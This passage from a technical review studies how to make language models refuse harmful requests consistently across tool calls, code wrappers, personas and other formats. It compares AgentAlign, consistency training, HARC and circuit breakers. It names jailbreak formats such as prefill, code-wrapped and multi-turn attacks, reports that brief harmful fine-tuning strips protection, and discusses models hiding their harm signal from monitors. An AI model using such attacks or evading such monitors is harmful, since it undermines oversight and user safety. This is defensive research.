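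Nawal and colleagues' results fit this idea, since the direction for written refusal pointed away from the direction for calling the tool in all seven models. Researchers could test it by measuring how strong the default is on benign tasks, then weakening it by steering without changing the harm score. If the default causes the higher threshold, the models should then refuse harmful tool requests at lower harm scores, closer to those at which they refuse in chat.

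## Training for recognition that does not depend on format

Training helps only if it addresses the reason a model complies with harmful requests in a given format. The model may fail to represent the request as harmful, as seems to happen with code-wrapped requests and the least familiar languages. It then needs safety examples in that format, and if it can't read the language or cipher at all, it first needs training on ordinary text written that way. Or the model may represent the harm and comply anyway, as with persona prompts and probably many tool calls. In that case, training has to change how the model responds to harm it already represents.

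A difference in the harm direction between formats matters only if something relies on the wrong direction. Rodríguez and colleagues found chat and tool directions with cosine similarities as low as 0.22. If a monitor built from chat data relies on the wrong direction, its developer can recompute it, but if the model's own later layers do, only further training can help.

### Safety examples with tools

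The most direct remedy is to train the model on refusals in the format where it fails to refuse. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this for tool use in *AgentAlign*. They point out that GPT-4o-mini and an early Gemini 2.0 Flash refused about 90% or more of AdvBench's harmful chat requests, but fewer than 20% of the harmful tasks in AgentHarm.

They started with 240 behaviour chains, sequences of one to five abstract actions, such as searching the web or managing files, that could serve a harmful purpose. For each action they wrote several interchangeable tools, so a chain of three actions with four tools each has 4³ = 64 versions. A language model then wrote harmful requests that use these tools, and legitimate requests that use the same chains, so that a model can't learn to refuse based only on which actions a task needs. Some of the legitimate requests, such as those for security testing,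 closely resemble harmful ones.

Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the refusals for the harmful requests, and Mistral Large carried out the legitimate ones with simulated tools. Another 4,010 tool-use examples from other datasets brought the training set to 18,749 examples. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on it and tested them on AgentHarm. The harm gaps in the table are in percentage points and are calculated from the models' refusal rates.

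| Model | Harmful refused: before | Harmful refused: after | Benign refused: before | Benign refused: after | Harm gap: before | Harm gap: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0.0% | 79.5% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 0 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 5.7% | 22 | 80 |
| Functionary-Small | 52.8% | 88.6% | 0.6% | 12.5% | 52 | 76 |

The training produces these large gains with only a modest loss on benign tasks, but it needs benign examples to keep that loss small. When Zhang and colleagues left them out of Qwen's training, its score on benign tasks fell from 64.2% to about 35%. Telling a trained model in the prompt to refuse harmful requests interfered more with benign tasks. It raised Qwen's refusals of harmful tasks to 97.2%, but also its refusals of benign tasks to 29.0%.

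The refusal rates suggest that training made Functionary-Small, a version of Llama-3.1-8B made for tool use, readier to refuse tool requests but no better at telling which ones are harmful. Its d′, which measures how well refusals distinguish harmful from benign tasks, was about 2.6 before training and 2.4 after, while the threshold measure c fell from 1.2 to about 0. The d′ before training is uncertain because it depends on a single refused benign task, but that uncertainty is too small to explain the fall in c. The same calculation isn't possible for Ministral, which refused nothing before training. Nobody has measured the harm signal inside these models before and after the training.

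Later methods give the model more options or more detailed feedback. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes one that uses reinforcement learning to teach an agent to carry out benign requests, refuse malicious ones and ask the user to confirm sensitive actions. Another method turns the model's own failures into training examples. *Beyond Task Completion* also notes that this work mostly covers agents with structured tools, where each call specifies the agent's next action. When an agent clicks on a screen, there is no such description.

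### Formats left out of training

AgentHarm's tasks are new to these models, but their format isn't, since both the training and the test use tools described by schemas. A model could learn one rule for refusing in chat and another for refusing with tools, and still have no rule for the next format. To find out whether it has learned something more general, a researcher has to leave a format out of training and test on it. One way to express the result is

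transfer = gain in the format left out / gain in a format used in training

where the gain is the increase in the harm gap. A value near 1 would mean that the training works equally well in the new format, and a value near 0 that it only works where the model practised.

Some results from earlier sections give a rough estimate of how well training carries over between formats. The fine-tuned 7B model in *DeShortcut-Align* improved about two thirds as much without the chat template as with it, although it also refused many more harmless requests. Tülu 3's post-training raised the harm gap for Cyrillic look-alike letters by about as much as for plain text.

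The most practical version of this test is whether chat refusals carry over to tool calls. Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned several models on plain-text refusals, with no tool calls in the training data, then measured how often the models called a tool for 296 harmful behaviours that weren't in training. Three combinations of model and training method still called the tool for 95% to 99% of benign requests. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls, but it also called the tool less often for benign requests (80.7%). Qwen2.5-7B began repeating tool-call tokens, and Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool on benign requests.

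Nawal and colleagues conclude that training on written refusals doesn't reliably control tool calls. That seems right, though each result comes from a single training run, and some of the failures look more like damage from the fine-tuning than refusal training not carrying over to tool calls. They recommend comparing equal amounts of training on refusals only, tool decisions only, and both.

Even training that fully restored the chat refusal signal might not be enough, because in *Behavior Beyond Text*, resetting that signal reversed fewer than half of the unsafe calls in four of five models.

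### Matching answers and matching activations

Consistency training teaches a model to behave on a disguised request as it does on the plain version. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of doing this.

The simpler way matches outputs. The model first answers the plain harmful request, normally with a refusal. Fine-tuning then teaches it to give the same answer y to the disguised request, by minimising

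output loss = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | disguised request, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

This loss depends only on the words of the answer. A model could reduce it by recognising the harm in the disguised request, or by learning to refuse anything that resembles a jailbreak.

The other way matches activations. It compares the residual stream on the disguised request with the stored activations of the original model on the plain one:

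activation loss = average of ‖h(disguised) − h₀(plain)‖²

The average covers all layers and the tokens shared by the ends of the two prompts. Suppose that at one shared token the plain request gives (3, 4) and the disguised one gives (1, 4), where the first number represents harm. The loss at that token is (3 − 1)² = 4, and since the plain activations are fixed, training can lower it only by raising the first number for the disguised request. If the loss reached zero, any probe applied to the shared tokens would give both versions the same score. This method comes closest of those here to training format invariance directly.

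Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations could reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's wrong answer. When they copied the activations from a neutral question into a leading version of it, the share of questions on which Gemma 2 2B avoided sycophancy rose from 49% to 86%. Copying them at a single layer raised it only to 65%.

The jailbreaks were HarmBench requests disguised with role-play, added text, or long lists of harmless requests, and included only cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. The table shows results for two of the five models.

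| Model and training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildGuardTest | Harmless answered, XSTest | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, untrained | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Gemini, outputs matched | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemini, activations matched | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B, untrained | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
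| Gemma, outputs matched | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemma, activations matched | 56.3% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 100.0% |

Matching outputs stopped far more attacks than matching activations, but Gemini then refused about a quarter of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak, which are written to look like jailbreaks. Counting those refusals makes the comparison closer. WildGuardTest's harmful prompts have a similar style, so the two sets together give a rough harm gap. If every failed attack is a refusal, Gemini's gap was 51 points before training, 65 after matching outputs and 71 after matching activations. The six-point difference between the methods is well within the uncertainty, since the harmless set has only 105 prompts. Matching outputs was clearly better on ClearHarm and XSTest, whose harmful and harmless prompts are less alike.

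The training used no harmless requests, which probably explains much of the over-refusal. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding some would fix it. Their test also mixed jailbreak types from training with new ones, and they don't report the two separately, so the results don't show how well either method transfers to a new format.

Training a model to match outputs and training it to match activations appear to change it in different ways. In a sycophancy experiment on Gemma 3 4B, matching outputs moved the activations for the two versions of a prompt further apart, while matching activations hardly reduced the output loss. This suggests that a model can learn to answer both versions the same way without representing them similarly. But the experiment wasn't about harm, and it measured distance across all directions in the residual stream, so the harm scores of the two versions could have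 moved closer together even though the activations moved apart overall.

### Which formats the activation loss could cover

Nobody has applied the activation loss to JSON, other languages or tools. It would suit some of these much better than others, because it compares only tokens that the two prompts share. If a disguise adds text before a request, the prompts share the whole request. If the format changes the request itself, as translation, encoding and JSON do, the prompts are likely to share only the closing markers of the chat template. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at those markers mostly track whether the model refuses, so the loss would teach the model to prepare the same decision about refusing, not to recognise the harm in the same way.

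Tool schemas are the most promising case. They usually come before the user's message, which can stay identical, so the loss could compare activations across the entire request with and without tools. But a model with tools should process a benign task differently from a model that can only talk about it, so developers could apply the loss only to harmful requests, or only to the tokens of the request and not the markers after it.

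For the other formats, a developer could add the same short text after both versions of a request, as David and Fomin did for their probes, and match the activations over that text, though this is also untested.

### Transfer from one kind of attack to another

Output matching has a further weakness, according to Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*. The target answers are fixed in advance, so the model may memorise them instead of learning to ignore the disguise. In their version, the model writes its own answer to the disguised request, and a frozen copy of the original model scores each word of that answer as if it had received the plain request:

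δₜ = log P_model(yₜ | disguised) − log P_copy(yₜ | plain)

If the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 after the disguised request, and the copy gives it 0.001 after the plain one, then δ = ln 600, or about 6.4. Training lowers the average δ over the model's own answers, so "Sure" becomes rarer. The model keeps writing new answers as it changes, so training corrects the mistakes it currently makes.

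They trained three models on 100 HarmBench requests that another language model had rewritten as jailbreaks, and tested them on 100 other requests rewritten in the same way. Both the fixed-target method and the new method reduced attack success from between 32% and 38% to 4% or less. The methods differed when they trained a separate attacker against each model. Against Qwen3-4B, the attacker succeeded on 12% of requests with fixed targets and on none with the new method. Against Qwen3-8B, the rates were 4% and 1%. The paper's abstract makes the fixed-target version sound weaker than these results show. Fixed targets also seriously damaged gpt-oss-20b, whose accuracy on three tests of general ability fell below 10%.

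The attacker could invent wordings that the models hadn't seen, which makes this a better test than a fixed set of prompts. But the attacker still wrote its attacks in prose, and Han and colleagues held out behaviours but not formats.

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 27B against one problem and tested it on others, which is closer to a test on a held-out format. One of these other problems is the prefill attack, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, such as an enthusiastic agreement. Output matching on jailbreaks lowered the increase in compliance caused by prefilling from 0.52 to 0.34 and reduced sycophancy by more than half.

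But the jailbreak training didn't reduce jailbreaks. The attack success rate on ClearHarm was 49% before it and 51% after, whereas Irpan and colleagues had reduced the rate for the same model from 76.4% to 11.0%. The two studies used different training setups, and the lower starting rate suggests that their test prompts differed too. The success of output matching therefore depends on details that nobody has identified.

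Transfer can also be harmful. Gemma models often give distressed answers when a user keeps rejecting their work, so Gautam and colleagues trained a Gemma model to stay calm. The calmer model was much easier to jailbreak, with a success rate of 0.87. The researchers suggest that it had learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. Training a model to treat JSON or tool requests exactly like chat could be a similar mistake if some of the differences in treatment are useful.

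Gautam and colleagues also measured activations, again on sycophancy prompts. Three methods that match something inside the model shifted its activations in similar directions. Output matching shifted them in a different direction, which was partly opposite in deeper layers. This supports the earlier finding that the two kinds of training work differently. However, neither study measured a harm direction, so it's still unclear whether either kind improves recognition of harm.

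### Coupling harm and refusal

*HARC* acts directly on the harm and refusal signals. It aims to train a model so that the two appear together, and an attack that suppresses only one should then no longer work. It uses the four directions described earlier, for harm and refusal in the prompt and in the answer.

For each prompt, let p_harm be the cosine between the activation at the last instruction token and the harm direction, and p_ref the cosine between the activation after the closing markers and the refusal direction. The loss for a harmful prompt is

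max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

with m = 0.5, and for a harmless prompt it is

max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

This kind of function is called a hinge loss because it is zero once a value passes a set point and otherwise grows linearly with the distance from that point. A harmful prompt with p_harm = 0.35 and p_ref = 0.10 has a loss of 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.55. If training raises p_ref to 0.30, the loss drops to 0.35, and it reaches zero when both cosines are at least 0.5. A harmless prompt with cosines of 0.12 and −0.05 has a loss of 0.12, so training pushes down its harm score but not its refusal score.

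The formula doesn't link the two scores. The harmful prompt would have the same loss of 0.55 if its scores were swapped. Training raises both scores on the same prompts, in the hope that the model learns to produce them together, including on prompts it hasn't seen.

The same loss applies to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the answer, using the answer directions. Two more terms complete the total:

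total = prompt loss + answer loss + refusal loss + 10 × change on benign answers

The refusal loss is the ordinary loss for training a model to write refusals to harmful prompts. The last term measures how far the model's word probabilities on benign answers have moved from the original model's, and its large weight protects general ability.

Chua and colleagues apply the coupling only at layers where the four directions are cleanly arranged. They score each layer by multiplying four numbers:

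(1 − |cos(harm, refusal)| in the prompt) × (1 − |cos(harm, refusal)| in the answer) × |cos(prompt harm, answer harm)| × |cos(prompt refusal, answer refusal)|

The product is high only if harm and refusal are separate in both the prompt and the answer, and each has a similar direction in both. Training starts with the two best layers and expands to four over the first 1,000 of 4,000 steps. The final four are layers 25 to 28 in Llama-3.1-8B and 21 to 24 in Qwen2.5-7B.

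The method updates the directions every 200 steps as the model changes. It computes new directions from the current model, combines them with the old ones using weights of 0.3 for the new and 0.7 for the old, and scales the result back to length one.

### What coupling did for code-wrapped requests

Chua and colleagues tested four attacks: rewritten requests, persuasion, nested fictional scenarios, and code-wrapped requests. They report a judge's average rating of how harmful the answers were, rescaled from 0 to 1, although they call it an attack success rate. The average over the four attacks fell more than fourfold in both models, from 0.430 to 0.092 in Llama and from 0.632 to 0.133 in Qwen. The table compares the coupled models with the originals and with models fine-tuned on the same data using only the refusal loss.

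| Test | Llama: original | Llama: refusal loss only | Llama: coupled | Qwen: original | Qwen: refusal loss only | Qwen: coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten | 0.470 | 0.047 | 0.060 | 0.748 | 0.157 | 0.140 |
| Persuasion | 0.655 | 0.037 | 0.010 | 0.728 | 0.275 | 0.040 |
| Nested fiction | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.637 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Code-wrapped | 0.350 | 0.455 | 0.290 | 0.417 | 0.505 | 0.340 |
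| Harmless questions refused (XSTest) | 0.109 | 0.239 | 0.035 | 0.091 | 0.339 | 0.026 |

The averages combine very different results for prose and code. Harmfulness fell about 17-fold in Llama and 11-fold in Qwen over the three prose attacks, but only 1.2-fold in both models for code-wrapped requests. The coupled models also refused fewer harmless questions than the originals did, so the gains on prose don't come from indiscriminate refusal.

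The training data consists of harmful requests from the circuit breakers dataset and ordinary conversations from UltraChat, and it includes none of the test prompts. The code-wrapped requests are therefore the closest thing to a held-out format in any of these studies, and the results on them are poor. Training on refusals alone made the answers to these requests more harmful, which a developer who tested only prose would have missed because the answers to all three prose attacks became less harmful.

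Coupling helps a little with code. The full method scored 0.290 on code-wrapped requests in Llama and 0.340 in Qwen, compared with 0.390 and 0.490 for a version with only the refusal and benign terms. Coupling only the answer scored 0.220 in Llama, and coupling only the prompt scored 0.270 in Qwen, both better than the full method. With 100 prompts and one training run for each version, these differences may be due to chance. The larger models improved more, from 0.688 to 0.242 in Llama-3.1-70B and from 0.632 to 0.438 in Qwen2.5-72B.

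After training, the activations for persona prompts and rewritten requests moved close to those for plain harmful requests on both the harm and refusal scores. Persona prompts already had a high harm score, so for them the change was in refusal. Rewritten requests had scored below benign ones for harm in Llama, so the model's recognition of them seems to have changed too, at least as this direction measures it. Code-wrapped requests still scored close to benign prompts, both in the prompt and in the answer, so coupling repaired neither recognition nor refusal for them.

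Chua and colleagues explain this by saying that the loss can only amplify a signal that is already there, because its gradient (the push it gives to the activations) shrinks with the size of the projection. For a cosine, the opposite is true. The gradient of p with respect to an activation h has length

√(1 − p²) / ‖h‖

which is largest when p is zero. A code-wrapped prompt perpendicular to both directions would have a loss of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and would receive the strongest push of all, if it were in the training data. A simpler explanation is that it wasn't. The model learned to raise both scores for requests that look harmful to it, and code-wrapped requests still don't.

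If so, the failure is easier to fix than it seems. Chua and colleagues suggest using such attacks when computing the directions, but including code-wrapped requests in the training loss would be more direct. The loss would also need benign tasks in the same wrapper, so that the model doesn't just learn to treat code as harmful. The model would then need to be tested on a third format, used neither to compute the directions nor in the training loss. The answer loss may also need different data. The harmful prompts in training are paired with refusals, so the loss apparently never acts on a partly written harmful answer, which is where the signal for code-wrapped requests first becomes visible.

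Adding preference training, which rewards safe answers over unsafe ones, reduced the code-wrapped score to 0.060 in Llama and 0.190 in Qwen. But it made the coupled Qwen model worse on all three prose attacks, and Llama refused harmless requests more often. Someone who has the model's weights can also easily undo coupling. Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples removed the protection from Llama.

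### Circuit breakers

*HARC* belongs to a line of methods that began with circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024. Circuit breakers change the model's activations for harmful content to be perpendicular to the original ones, which disrupts the answer, and leave the activations for benign content as they were. The method requires only that the model represent harmful content in a way that training can pick out, not that the model refuse.

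Later tests have had mixed results. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a multi-turn attack worked nearly as often on a protected Llama model as on the original. Chua and colleagues retrained circuit breakers on their two models as a comparison. In Llama, the average harmfulness over the four attacks fell from 0.430 to 0.120, with almost no increase in refusals of harmless questions. In Qwen, it fell only from 0.632 to 0.509, even after they lengthened the training and tried different layers. Harmfulness on code-wrapped requests was 0.277 in Llama and 0.392 in Qwen, so circuit breakers share coupling's weakness on code. In Llama, the two methods did about equally well on these requests.

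Attack scores can be misleading on their own. A related method, RepBend, lowered Qwen's score on code-wrapped requests to 0.025, by far the lowest of any method, but the resulting model refused every harmless question in XSTest.

### Whether the harm direction still works as a monitor

Developers may want to use the same harm direction both to train a model and to monitor it in use. Training against the direction could make it less reliable for monitoring, but none of these studies tested this.

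A monitor's fixed direction could gradually stop fitting the model as training changes it. Chua and colleagues recompute their directions during training for this reason. Circuit breakers should cause a larger mismatch, since they deliberately move harmful activations away from their original positions. Training a new probe on the changed model is an easy fix.

A harder problem is that the harm direction may come to measure refusal instead. After coupling, the cosine between the harm and refusal directions rose substantially in the trained layers and those after them. As the two directions become more alike, a high harm score increasingly means just that the model is about to refuse. A monitor is most valuable when the model recognises harm but complies anyway, and such a score would miss those cases. The monitor would be less necessary if harm always led to refusal, but the results on code-wrapped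 requests show that coupled models aren't close to that.

The model might also learn to lower its harm score without becoming safer. This risk is greatest when training penalises a high score on the model's own bad behaviour, because the model can then avoid the penalty by hiding the signal instead of behaving well. Coupling instead penalises low scores on harmful prompts, but its loss on harmless prompts, which are ordinary conversations, pushes harm scores down. This might weaken the signal for harmful requests that resemble ordinary conversation, such as the early turns of a gradual attack.

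Training a model to match outputs does not directly target any harm direction, though the activations may still drift. Training it to match activations looks safest for an existing monitor, because it moves the activations for disguised requests towards those of the original model, where the monitor's direction came from.

One fairly small experiment could check all of this. Before training, a researcher would set aside some formats and train a probe that is not used in the loss. After training, both this probe and a newly trained one would score harmful and benign requests in those formats, especially harmful requests that the model still carries out. If the new probe did well and the old one didn't, the signal would have moved. If both did worse than before, the training would have damaged recognition itself, even if it raised the refusal rate.
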